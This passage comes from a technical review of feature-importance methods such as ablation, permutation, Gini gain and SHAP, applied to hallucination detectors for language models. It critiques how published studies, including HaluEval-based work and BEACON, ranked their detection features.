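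When each feature is scored by its own AUROC, correlated features don't affect each other's scores, so near-duplicates rank equally high. The score therefore doesn't show whether a feature adds anything to the others. It can also miss features that work only in combination. Suppose two independent yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time, and an answer is hallucinated exactly when they differ. Each feature has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself, but together they identify every hallucination. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) screened features one at a time to cut 4,096 internal activations to 300, a method that would discard such a pair.

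### Regression coefficients

A logistic regression gives each feature a weight, but the raw weights depend on the features' units, and one token of length is a much smaller change than one nat of entropy. Researchers therefore standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight is then the change in z, the total that the regression converts into a probability, when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

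When two features are near-duplicates, one rarely changes without the other, so the data barely determine their separate weights. If A and B are almost equal, weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 2 and −1 all give nearly the same z. If a third feature, C, has a weight of 0.7, ranking by weight puts A first and B last with the first pair of weights, but C first with the second.

Penalising large weights makes the choice of weights for correlated features more stable but not more meaningful. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and set the rest to zero. A penalty on the squared weights favours spreading the weight evenly across the group.

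Even features unrelated to the outcome can get sizeable weights. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations in which two near-identical features had no connection to the outcome. In their linear model, one feature had a weight of 0.36 and the other −0.36. Their effects cancel as long as the two features rise and fall together.

### Removing and adding features

Ablation measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when the developer removes a feature and trains it again:

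importance of feature j = AUROC with all features − AUROC with all except j

This is the most direct measure for a developer deciding what to stop computing. In the example, removing either A or B alone loses nothing because the other replaces it. But a developer who concluded that both were useless and dropped them would lose 0.13.

Adding features one at a time has a similar problem, because each feature's gain depends on which features the classifier already has. Feature A adds 0.20 if it comes first, 0.13 after C and nothing after B. The small gain from overall entropy in the HALT ablation may likewise depend on the other features in the classifier.

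A feature that helps produce the outcome can also have almost no ablation importance. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the outcome depended equally on the fourth and fifth features, and the third was a near-copy of the fourth. Ablation identified only the fifth as important. According to Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the most reliable check for this problem is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain the model.

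Retraining also takes time and adds randomness, so a difference of a few thousandths may be noise. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that ablation compares two classifiers, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the answers without retraining the classifier, so the feature no longer carries information about each answer.

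importance of feature j = error after shuffling j − error before shuffling

The error can be any measure of inaccuracy, and researchers usually average over several shuffles. Fisher and colleagues divide the error after shuffling by the original error instead of subtracting, so a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the error and 1 means it has no effect.

Suppose the classifier in the example uses A and C but ignores B, and that the AUROCs in the first table are the best achievable with each combination of features. Shuffling A leaves only the information in C, so AUROC falls by at least 0.13, to 0.65 or less. Shuffling C lowers AUROC by at least 0.08. Shuffling B has no effect because the classifier ignores it, even though B is as informative as A.

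#### Impossible combinations

Shuffling a feature also breaks its relationship to the other features. An answer's minimum log-probability can't be higher than its mean, but shuffling the minimums could pair a mean of −1.0 with a minimum of −0.1. The classifier wasn't trained on any such answer, so its output may be arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status, where shuffling either feature creates records of pregnant men.

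They argue that this exaggerates the importance of correlated features. In their simulation, ten features determined an outcome, and the first five had equal weights. When all ten were independent, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, both ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order because they extend a straight-line relationship to regions without data.

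In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two near-identical features had weights of 0.36 and −0.36, so their effects cancelled until one was shuffled. Permutation importance therefore identified both as relevant to an outcome they had no connection with. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test to detect when shuffling has pushed a model into combinations of features unlike those in its data.

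#### Conditional permutation

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, proposed a shuffle that accounts for the other features. In effect, it swaps a feature's values only between answers that are otherwise similar, which avoids most impossible combinations.

This also changes what the score measures. Among answers with the same perplexity, average entropy hardly varies, so shuffling it does little and A's importance falls to about zero. Hooker and Mentch derive the size of the change for a linear model with squared error. The expected cost per answer of an ordinary shuffle is

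2 × weight² × variance of the feature

For a conditional shuffle, the relevant variance is what remains in a feature once the other features are known. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the original variance, so the importance falls by 81%. Removing a feature and retraining reduces the scores of correlated features by the same proportion.

*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* concludes that whether it is a mistake to give correlated features high scores depends on the use, since in genetics a group of correlated markers can help locate the one that matters. For a detector, ordinary permutation is useful for finding which input would do the most damage if it became corrupted, while conditional permutation is more useful for deciding whether to drop a feature.

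### Split gain

Training a tree-based classifier also produces an importance score for each feature. Each split divides a group of answers in two, and its gain is the improvement in fit. One common measure of fit is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of hallucinated answers in a group. It is 0 when all the answers have the same label and 0.5 when half are hallucinated.

Suppose a group has 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers. A split on entropy puts 40 hallucinated and 20 correct answers on one side, and 10 hallucinated and 30 correct on the other. The impurities are 0.444 and 0.375, and

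gain = 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.444 + 0.4 × 0.375) = 0.083

A feature's importance is the sum of its gains over all the trees, with gains from splitting larger groups counting for more. Boosted trees normally measure gain as the reduction in training loss rather than in Gini impurity, and some software reports the average gain per split instead of the total.

Gain is biased towards features with many possible split points. The number of meanings among ten answers runs from 1 to 10, which allows at most nine splits. Mean log-probability can take a different value for each of 500 answers, which allows 499 splits. Even if neither feature is related to hallucination, the best of 499 splits is likely to have a higher gain by chance than the best of nine. A ranking by gain may therefore put log-probability statistics above counts and yes-or-no features for reasons unrelated to their usefulness.

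In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated this with 120 observations and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 or 20 categories. When none was informative, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. When the researchers made the two-category feature informative, with the outcome occurring in 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other, Gini importance still failed to identify it.

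Permutation importance did much better on the same problem, ranking the informative feature first in 92–96% of runs with the standard random forest. When the two rates were 45% and 55%, it did so in only 19–24% of runs, about the 20% expected from guessing among five features. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) later introduced a corrected impurity importance that removes the bias towards features with many categories and is almost as fast as the original.

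Gain is also calculated on the training data, so splits that fit noise increase a feature's importance score. When features A and B are near-duplicates, each tree splits on whichever fits slightly better, so small chance differences in the data can determine how gain is divided between them. In boosted trees, a split on A also leaves little for B to improve, because later trees are fitted to the remaining errors.

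### Shapley values and SHAP

A feature's contribution depends on which features are added before it. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the contribution over every possible order, of which there are six in the example.

| Order of adding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
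| C, A, B | 0.13 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.103 |

Every row adds up to 0.28, the total improvement over guessing, so the averages do too. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same features come first. If there are M features and v(S) is the result with only the features in set S, then

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)], summed over every set S that doesn't contain j

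Here |S| is the number of features in S. For A, the formula adds 1/3 × 0.20 for coming first, 1/6 × 0 for following B, 1/6 × 0.13 for following C and 1/3 × 0 for coming last, which again gives 0.088.

Near-duplicate features split their credit, so the ranking depends on how many of them the researcher includes. With only A and C, A gets 0.165 and C gets 0.115. Adding B, which contributes no new information, moves C to first place. With a third near-duplicate, A's share would fall to 0.061.

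#### Explaining predictions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the same formula to a single prediction instead of overall accuracy. Here v(S) is the classifier's expected output when only the features in S are known. Each feature's SHAP value is its share of the difference between the classifier's output for this answer and the average output.

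For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is weight × (value − average value). The earlier regression was z = −2 − (minimum log-probability) + 1.5 × (semantic entropy). If the two features average −0.80 and 0.40 over all answers, the average z is −0.60. For the answer with a minimum log-probability of −1.20 and a semantic entropy of 0.90, the SHAP values are 0.40 and 0.75. Adding them to −0.60 gives 0.55, the same z as before.

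Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction into a sum of feature contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the prediction as before with every combination of the other features.

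To rank features, researchers usually average the absolute SHAP values over many answers. This measures how much each feature moves the detector's output. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so a useless feature ranks high if the classifier has overfitted and reacts strongly to it. Ewald and colleagues describe a related method, SAGE, that divides the model's accuracy among the features instead of its predictions.

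#### Filling in absent features

A trained classifier needs a value for every feature, so SHAP has to fill in the absent ones. There are two main ways to do this:

- Observational: average the output over values that are likely given the known features
- Interventional: average the output over values drawn without regard to the known features

Suppose a classifier computes z = 2 × A and doesn't use B, which is closely correlated with A. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 for the answer in question. When only B is known, the observational method uses the correlation to estimate A as about 1, which gives an output of about 2. The interventional method doesn't use the correlation, so it leaves A at its average of 0 and gives an output of 0.

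| Known features | Observational output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of A | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP value of B | 1 | 0 |

The observational version gives half the credit to a feature the classifier never uses. The interventional version avoids this but, like ordinary permutation, can evaluate the classifier on impossible combinations of feature values.

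Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then replaced each applicant's features with average values in order of their SHAP values. The interventional order reduced the predicted risk much more because it picked features the model used. In another test, they made an artificial drug response depend on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because the lasso model had kept only some of the genes in each correlated group. A developer debugging a detector should therefore prefer the interventional version, while a researcher looking for signals associated with hallucination may prefer the observational one. A published SHAP ranking is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't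 state which version was used.

### When equally good classifiers disagree

Measures that examine only one trained classifier have another limitation, because an equally accurate classifier might use different features. In the example, one classifier could use A and C and another B and C. Both have an AUROC of 0.78, but permutation importance ranks B last for the first classifier and A last for the second. Small differences in the training data or the random seed could determine which one a developer gets.

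Fisher and colleagues call a collection of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The set contains every model of a chosen type whose error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. They report the lowest and highest importance scores that any model in the set gives a feature, instead of a single score.

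Among classifiers with an AUROC of 0.78, some use A instead of B and others use B instead of A, so the lowest permutation importance of each is zero. No classifier can exceed 0.70 without C, so shuffling C always lowers AUROC by at least 0.08. Shuffling A and B together always lowers it by at least 0.13. These minimums describe the prediction problem and not just one classifier. If a feature's highest importance is low, a developer can drop it with little loss of AUROC whichever of these classifiers they choose.

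Fisher and colleagues showed how to compute the range for some simpler types of model, but not for neural networks. A developer can approximate the range by training many classifiers with different seeds, settings and subsets of features, keeping those with nearly the best accuracy, and comparing their rankings. This may miss the extremes, so the true range could be wider.

### Checking a ranking

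The easiest way to check a ranking is to repeat the analysis with different random seeds, as Strobl and colleagues recommended in 2007. Repeating only the shuffles shows whether the permutation scores are stable for one trained classifier, while repeating the training as well shows how much the ranking depends on that classifier.

A ranking can also change with the sample of answers used to compute it. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) ranked features by SHAP values for the same boosted-tree model of bike rentals 1,000 times, each time with a different sample of 50 observations. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%.

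*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) proposes confidence intervals for feature ranks. The method compares every pair of features with a paired t-test and corrects for the number of tests. If a feature scores significantly lower than two of nine others and significantly higher than five, its rank is between third and fifth. The intervals all contain the true ranks simultaneously with 95% confidence, so a reader can pick out the leading features afterwards without invalidating the result. They account only for uncertainty from the choice of sample, and a newly trained classifier could have different true ranks. The paper also develops tests of whether an observed order is correct.

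Grouping related features removes much of the disagreement between methods. If A and B count as one feature, the pair ranks above C on all three measures in the example.

| Measure | A and B together | C |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Removed | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapley share | 0.165 | 0.115 |

Researchers who score features in groups should choose the groups before they see the scores, for instance by putting together all features with a correlation above 0.9, or all those computed from token probabilities. A group's score doesn't show which of its features matter, and a large group may rank high simply because it contains more features.

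Importance scores that depend on accuracy should come from answers the classifier wasn't trained on. Ewald and colleagues cite an experiment in which pure noise features appeared important on the training data. Another safeguard they describe is to shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier and recompute the scores many times. This shows how high a feature can score when nothing predicts the label, and a real score should be well above that level.

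A held-out part of a dataset has the same kinds of question, language model and labelling errors as the rest. If the labels wrongly penalise long answers, length will rank high in both parts. Testing on other datasets and language models shows whether a ranking holds more widely, and it may not. The TopK score, for example, was a useful signal on reading comprehension for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-4.1-mini.

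## What published rankings found and how well they hold up

Several studies have ranked output-level features by importance, each with different features, classifiers and measures. Two publish enough figures to check the ranking against the accuracy results. One uses four token-probability features, and the other uses 31 features from repeated answers and token probabilities. In both, the ranking probably depends partly on how the researchers built their test data.

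### Four token-probability features

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, trained a detector on four numbers per text. They used teacher forcing with seven scoring models, most of which had not written the text they scored. The features are:

- Minimum probability: the lowest probability the scoring model gives to any token in the text
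- Average probability: the mean over all the tokens
- Maximum deviation: the largest gap, at any position, between the probability of the scoring model's favourite token and that of the token in the text
- Minimum spread: the smallest gap, at any position, between the most likely and the least likely token in the vocabulary

The least likely of tens of thousands of tokens has a probability close to zero, so the minimum spread is in practice the lowest probability that the most likely token has at any position. The table shows the features for the two earlier versions of "It opened in 1925".

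| Feature | Five years, nearly tied | 1889 at 0.69, 1925 at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average probability | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Maximum deviation | 0 | 0.39 |
| Minimum spread | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Deviation is high when the scoring model gives another token a much higher probability than the one in the text, and spread is low when it gives no token a much higher probability than the rest. The minimum and average probabilities can't distinguish these two cases.

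The main benchmark was HaluEval, which has 10,000 items each for summarising, answering questions and continuing a dialogue. Each item has one correct and one hallucinated response, so guessing is right half the time. Quevedo and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two layers of 512 units on a tenth of the responses, then tested them on the rest.

#### The ranking by task and scoring model

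To rank the features, they trained the network on each one alone and compared its accuracy with that of all four together.

| Task and scoring model | All four | Minimum | Average | Deviation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-J | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Summaries, BART | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
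| Questions, GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Questions, BART | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Dialogue, GPT-J | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Dialogue, BART | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The last four columns are based on the assumption that the paper reports its single-feature results in the same order as it lists the features. That order is consistent with the paper's remark that deviation matters more for the larger models on dialogue, and with the regression weights, where average probability dominates for GPT-J on summaries.

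Quevedo and colleagues name the minimum and the average as the most meaningful features, especially for summaries and questions. The table only partly supports this, since each of the four features ranks first in at least one row and the minimum does so only once. With Llama 2 on questions, the minimum and the average are no better than guessing, while deviation alone nearly matches the detector that uses all four. In five of the nine rows, a single feature matches or slightly outperforms all four together.

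Some of the low scores may come from the scale of the features. The lowest token probability in a long text is often tiny, and a network given raw probabilities can barely distinguish 0.001 from 0.00001, whereas their logarithms, −6.9 and −11.5, are far apart. An accuracy of exactly 0.50 on balanced data is consistent with a network giving every text the same label, so the minimum log-probability might have ranked higher than the minimum probability did.

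#### A second ranking from the same data

The paper also ranks the features by their logistic regression weights, converted into odds multipliers. A multiplier of 10 means that raising the feature by one unit multiplies the odds of one of the two labels by ten. A multiplier of 1 means no effect, and 0.1 is as strong an effect as 10 but in the opposite direction.

Quevedo and colleagues treat only high multipliers as important. On questions, they conclude that spread is the most relevant feature for every scoring model. With Gemma as the scoring model, spread multiplies the odds by 21.5, while deviation divides them by 2,500 (a multiplier of 0.0004). If features are ranked by the size of their effect in either direction, spread ranks first for only three of the seven scoring models, deviation for another three, and average probability for BART.

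This ranking also conflicts with the first one. With GPT-J on questions, spread has the largest effect in the regression, with a multiplier of 223, but the lowest accuracy when used alone. Overlap between the features, which makes their separate weights unstable, is a more likely explanation than a difference in classifier quality, because the two classifiers were almost equally accurate there (0.75 and 0.77). An effect can also change direction between models. On questions, average probability has a multiplier of 11.3 with Llama 2 and 0.0017 with BART.

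The lowest token probability has a multiplier between 1.0 and 1.1 for five of the seven scoring models on all three tasks. This is consistent with the problem of scale, because a one-unit increase means raising this probability from 0 to 1, far more than it varies between real texts.

### Accuracy without the source

Quevedo and colleagues then gave the scoring models only the response, without the article or question. On summaries, accuracy stayed the same for one scoring model and rose for the other six.

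| Scoring model | Summaries, with article | Summaries alone | Answers, with question | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| BART | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| LED | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| OPT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-J | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The accuracy of 0.97 for LED on summaries with the article is doubtful. The paper gives an F1 of 0.76 for the same test, but on balanced data an accuracy of 0.97 would mean an F1 of about 0.97.

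A summary's faithfulness depends on its source article, so a detector that is right 99% of the time without seeing the article must be using some other feature of the summary. For comparison, ChatGPT was right 58.5% of the time when other researchers asked it to identify HaluEval's hallucinated summaries.

The most likely explanation is that the correct and hallucinated texts have different origins. Quevedo and colleagues attribute the benchmark's generated text to ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5. If ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated summaries and another writer wrote the correct ones, the two groups would differ in how predictable their wording is, which average token probability measures. A classifier could then score well on the benchmark by recognising the writer instead of detecting hallucinations. The writer's instructions could also make the two groups distinguishable, since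 text written to be plausible but false may differ in length or level of detail.

The result surprised Quevedo and colleagues, who checked that no test data had entered the training set. They suggest that the process that generated HaluEval left a probabilistic pattern in the summaries and answers. They point out that the effect did not appear in the dialogues and appeared with only some scoring models. But the dialogue results raise a similar doubt, because including the preceding conversation did not improve accuracy, which was 0.58–0.66 with it and 0.62–0.67 without it.

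Two other datasets in the paper support the explanation. HELM contains 3,582 sentences that six models wrote as continuations of Wikipedia articles, and each test uses correct and hallucinated sentences from a single model. Removing the preceding text lowered the detector's score in 33 of 42 combinations of scoring model and writer, as expected if the detector uses the context. The True-False dataset contains single statements about cities, animals, companies and similar topics, with no source text. The four features classified these statements with 38–57% accuracy, while a probe on a model's internal activations reached 69–92%.

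The paper recommends evaluating unsupervised methods on HaluEval instead of trained classifiers, which can learn the pattern. This may not be enough, because average probability alone gave 0.98 accuracy on summaries with GPT-J. An untrained score based on average probability could benefit from the same pattern once someone sets a threshold.

Average probability may therefore rank first among the features on summaries because it best identifies who wrote the text. In practice, the usual task is to detect false summaries among those written by a single model, and the ranking is weak evidence of which feature would do that best.

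### The ranking in BEACON

*BEACON* ranks 31 features by their gain in a boosted-tree classifier. All the answers come from one model, Mistral 7B. If every feature contributed equally, each would account for 3.2% of the total gain.

| Rank | Feature | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cluster entropy | 11.6% |
| 2 | Semantic entropy, 20 answers | 11.5% |
| 3 | Semantic entropy, 5 answers | 7.1% |
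| 4 | Highest uncertainty on a sub-question | 5.2% |
| 5 | Average disagreement between answers | 4.1% |
| 6 | Average similarity between answers | 3.7% |
| 12 | Average margin between the top two tokens | 2.3% |
| 13 | Maximum token entropy | 2.2% |
| 15 | Log-probability uncertainty at named entities | 2.1% |

The paper concludes that measures of disagreement between answers matter most and that a detector performs almost as well without token probabilities. The highest-ranked token-probability feature is twelfth.

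Several places in this order are arbitrary. First and second place differ by only 0.1 percentage points. The features in fifth and sixth place carry the same information, because the paper defines average disagreement as 1 minus average similarity. They therefore split one feature's gain, and their combined 7.8% would rank third. The three entropies at the top also measure nearly the same thing, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how cluster entropy differs from semantic entropy.

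#### A leading feature that points the wrong way

Cluster entropy is by far the strongest single feature in *BEACON* once its score is reversed. Its reported AUROC of 0.281 is the lowest of any single feature, but reversing the score raises it to 0.719, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy, which the paper names as the best single signal. *BEACON* treats the low AUROC as a paradox and concludes that cluster entropy is useful only in combination with other features.

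This weakens the paper's main claim, that combining signals raises AUROC by about 0.22 over the best single signal. The full detector's average AUROC of 0.812 is 0.09 higher than that of reversed cluster entropy.

It is also hard to explain why higher cluster entropy goes with correct answers in this data, while higher semantic entropy goes with incorrect ones, as usual. One possible reason is that the test set mixes questions from seven datasets with very different hallucination rates.

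Suppose dataset A has 25 hallucinated answers with an average entropy of 1.3 and 75 correct answers with an average of 1.2. Dataset B has 85 hallucinated answers with an average of 0.4 and 15 correct answers with an average of 0.3. Hallucinated answers have higher entropy in each dataset, but in the combined data they average 0.60 and correct answers average 1.05, because most of the hallucinated answers come from dataset B, where entropy is lower.

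#### Seven datasets in one test

*BEACON* also trained and tested the detector separately on each dataset.

| Dataset | Hallucinated | AUROC within the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 40.5% | 0.751 |
| PopQA (people, places and works) | 72.0% | 0.713 |
| TriviaQA | 29.7% | 0.649 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 85.0% | 0.647 |
| Natural Questions | 81.0% | 0.577 |
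| SQuAD 2.0 (including unanswerable questions) | 84.5% | 0.563 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 27.0% | 0.541 |

The average of the last column is 0.634, far below the 0.812 for the combined data. Part of the gap may come from training each separate detector on fewer questions, about 1,000 or less. Detectors can also score well on the combined test through a different ability.

AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every correct one. With the dataset sizes and hallucination rates that the paper lists, about 89% of these pairs contain answers from two different datasets. A score that knew only which dataset a question came from, and gave every question in it that dataset's hallucination rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.78. It would rank every MuSiQue answer as more suspicious than every BoolQ answer and could not distinguish two answers from the same dataset. (The listed sizes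 add up to 6,017 questions, although the paper gives the total as 7,617.)

The ranking by gain may therefore partly reflect which features reveal the dataset. The paper does not test this, but one step in its method makes it less likely. It standardised every feature separately within each dataset, so all seven datasets have the same average and spread on each feature. In the earlier example, this would remove the difference in average entropy between datasets A and B.

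Standardising can still leave traces of which dataset an answer came from, however. Entropy over five answers can take only seven values, and it is zero whenever all the answers agree. That zero becomes −0.8 in a dataset with an average entropy of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and −1.5 in one with an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A tree that splits at −1.2 separates the unanimous answers in the first dataset from those in the second. Boosted trees can combine many such splits, and each one that separates a dataset with few hallucinations from one with many adds to the feature's gain.

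Two simple ways to check this are to train on six datasets and test on the seventh, and to give a baseline classifier only the dataset's name. Calculating the importance scores within each dataset would also help, but *BEACON* doesn't report any of the three.

#### Labels based on similarity

The labels may also affect the ranking. *BEACON* counts an answer as correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and a reference answer's is at least 0.85. This can mislabel a correct but wordy answer as wrong, or a short answer with the wrong year as correct. Eight of the top eleven features measure how much the sampled answers differ in meaning or how their embeddings are spread. If wordy answers differ more both from each other and from a short reference, these features would predict the label even when the facts are right.

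This is also an inference, and it can't explain the cluster entropy result. Wordy answers should produce more groups, so this error would link high cluster entropy to the hallucinated label, but the paper found the opposite. The paper acknowledges that the labels are noisy and suggests having people check a sample.

#### Four features instead of 31

In a separate test, the full detector had an AUROC of 0.789, and a four-feature version had 0.780. The 0.009 difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.010 between training runs with different random seeds. A ten-feature version scored 0.766, lower than the four-feature one, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

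The four features include the two versions of semantic entropy and the leading embedding measures. According to the paper, the four account for about 30% of the total gain. The other 27 account for about 70% but add almost nothing to accuracy. Gain shows which features the trees used, not how much accuracy the detector would lose without them. The paper's conclusion that the remaining features are "essential, not redundant" therefore conflicts with its own results.

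The number of model calls the small version needs is less certain. *BEACON* reports five, but one of the two semantic entropies uses 20 answers.

It is also unclear whether the ranking would hold for another language model. Seven of the 31 features had average values that differed by more than a factor of three between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and most of these need token probabilities. The detector has not yet been tested on Llama's answers.

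### Rankings in other studies

#### Medical answers

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, built a detector called CHECK for answers about clinical trials. They ran each answer through five language models and computed the entropy, the rank of each token in the text and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens. They also measured how far the models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

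divergence = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)], summed over the tokens v

Here P and Q are two models' probabilities for the next token. If one model gives 0.9 to 1889 and 0.1 to 1925, and the other gives 0.5 to each, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities. The two leading groups of features were token uncertainty and divergence between models. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues argue that divergence detects errors that one model makes confidently and the others don't share. This fits the evidence that different models tend to repeat different errors.

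The prompts may have affected this ranking. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers from either the title of a trial alone or a full summary of it. With the title, 31% of its answers were hallucinated and 38% factual, and the rest were undecided. With the summary, 0.3% were hallucinated and 97% factual. Almost every hallucinated answer in the training data came from a title-only prompt, and 72% of the factual ones came from a summary prompt. A score based only on prompt type would have an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the detector. If answers written from a title are vaguer or less predictable than those written from a summary, token uncertainty would rank high partly because it reflects how much information the model had.

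The detector also had an AUROC of 0.96 on a second dataset, about medical disorders, which had no such difference in prompts. GPT-4o wrote the correct paragraphs and then rewrote them to be false. Using the same model for both versions removes the most obvious cue, but deliberately false text may still have a recognisable style. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues split the paragraphs into single claims, the AUROC on this dataset fell to 0.76.

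#### Effect sizes by task

In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues compared groups of features on their seven tasks. They recorded the largest effect size for each group and repeated this in up to 23 runs per task with different models and settings.

On the finance and law questions, token confidence (log-probabilities, entropies and margins) was the leading feature group in 15 of 23 runs. Many of the errors on these questions change a single detail. In one example, the correct answer was 15 December 2022 and the model answered 15 December 2021. On SQuAD, response dynamics (answer length and changes in confidence along the answer) led in 22 of 23 runs, and length was the strongest feature in that group. Semantic disagreement showed its clearest pattern on the ambiguous questions.

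Pawar and colleagues warn that the SQuAD result may reflect the format of the task. A correct answer there is a short extract from a passage, so a long answer stands out. On their long questions, entropy differed most towards the end of the response, but they had designed the last of every five sub-questions to be unanswerable. They also caution that the runs are not independent, since most repeat the same questions with one setting changed.

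Taking the largest effect in each group also favours groups with many features. With 200 answers, half of them hallucinated, chance alone gives a useless feature an effect size of around 0.1. If such features were independent, the largest effect among two would average about 0.16, and among 20 about 0.3. The token-confidence group has many features and the semantic group only a few, so token confidence has an advantage, although correlation among the features in each group makes it smaller.

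#### A sign that reverses between model sizes

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined how feature rankings differ between models on the same task. Their detector reads internal activations, so it is useful here only as a comparison. It divides each token's probability among seven sources, such as the retrieved documents, the user's question and the final LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations just before the model computes its output. They averaged each source's contribution within each of 18 parts of speech and ranked the resulting 126 features with SHAP.

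A large LayerNorm contribution to numerals was one of the strongest signs of hallucination in Llama 2 7B, but it was a sign of a correct response in Llama 2 13B, which was trained in much the same way. The top-ranked feature also varied, from the documents' contribution to nouns in both Llama 2 models to their contribution to prepositions and similar words in Llama 3 8B.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger Llama 2 model uses LayerNorm differently, but they don't test this. The results could also differ because the features overlap. The seven contributions to a token add up to its probability, so when one rises, others often fall, and two classifiers can weight the same features in opposite ways. Either way, a rule taken from the smaller model would mislead a developer who applied it to the larger one.

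#### Importance on the training task

Ha and Vo examined whether importance scores relate to accuracy on new tasks by training random forests on 4,096 internal activations, with and without four or five output features such as average log-probability and maximum entropy. Adding the output features usually improved accuracy on tasks the forests were not trained on, but in some cases reduced it. The output features ranked above the selected activations when they helped, but among the lower-ranked activations when they did not. Ha and Vo think the forests gave the output features too little weight in the latter cases because some activations were better predictors on the training task. A feature can therefore rank low because it was less useful than others on the training data, even if it would have been more reliable on other tasks.

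### What recurs and what changes

The next table compares the rankings. Its last column lists other influences on each ranking, most of which the studies did not test.

| Study | Measure | Main result | Other possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | Accuracy of each feature alone | Average, deviation or another feature, depending on task and scoring model | Who wrote each text |
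| *BEACON* | Gain | Disagreement between answers | Which dataset each question came from |
| *BEACON*, named entities only | Gain | 15th of 31 | Overlap with other token features |
| Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues | Importance in a combined classifier | Token uncertainty and divergence between models | How much information the prompt gave |
| Pawar and colleagues, finance and law | Largest effect size in a group | Token confidence | Number of features in each group |
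| Pawar and colleagues, SQuAD | Largest effect size in a group | Answer length | Format of the answers |
| Lu and colleagues | SHAP | Documents' contribution to nouns or prepositions | Overlap between the contributions |

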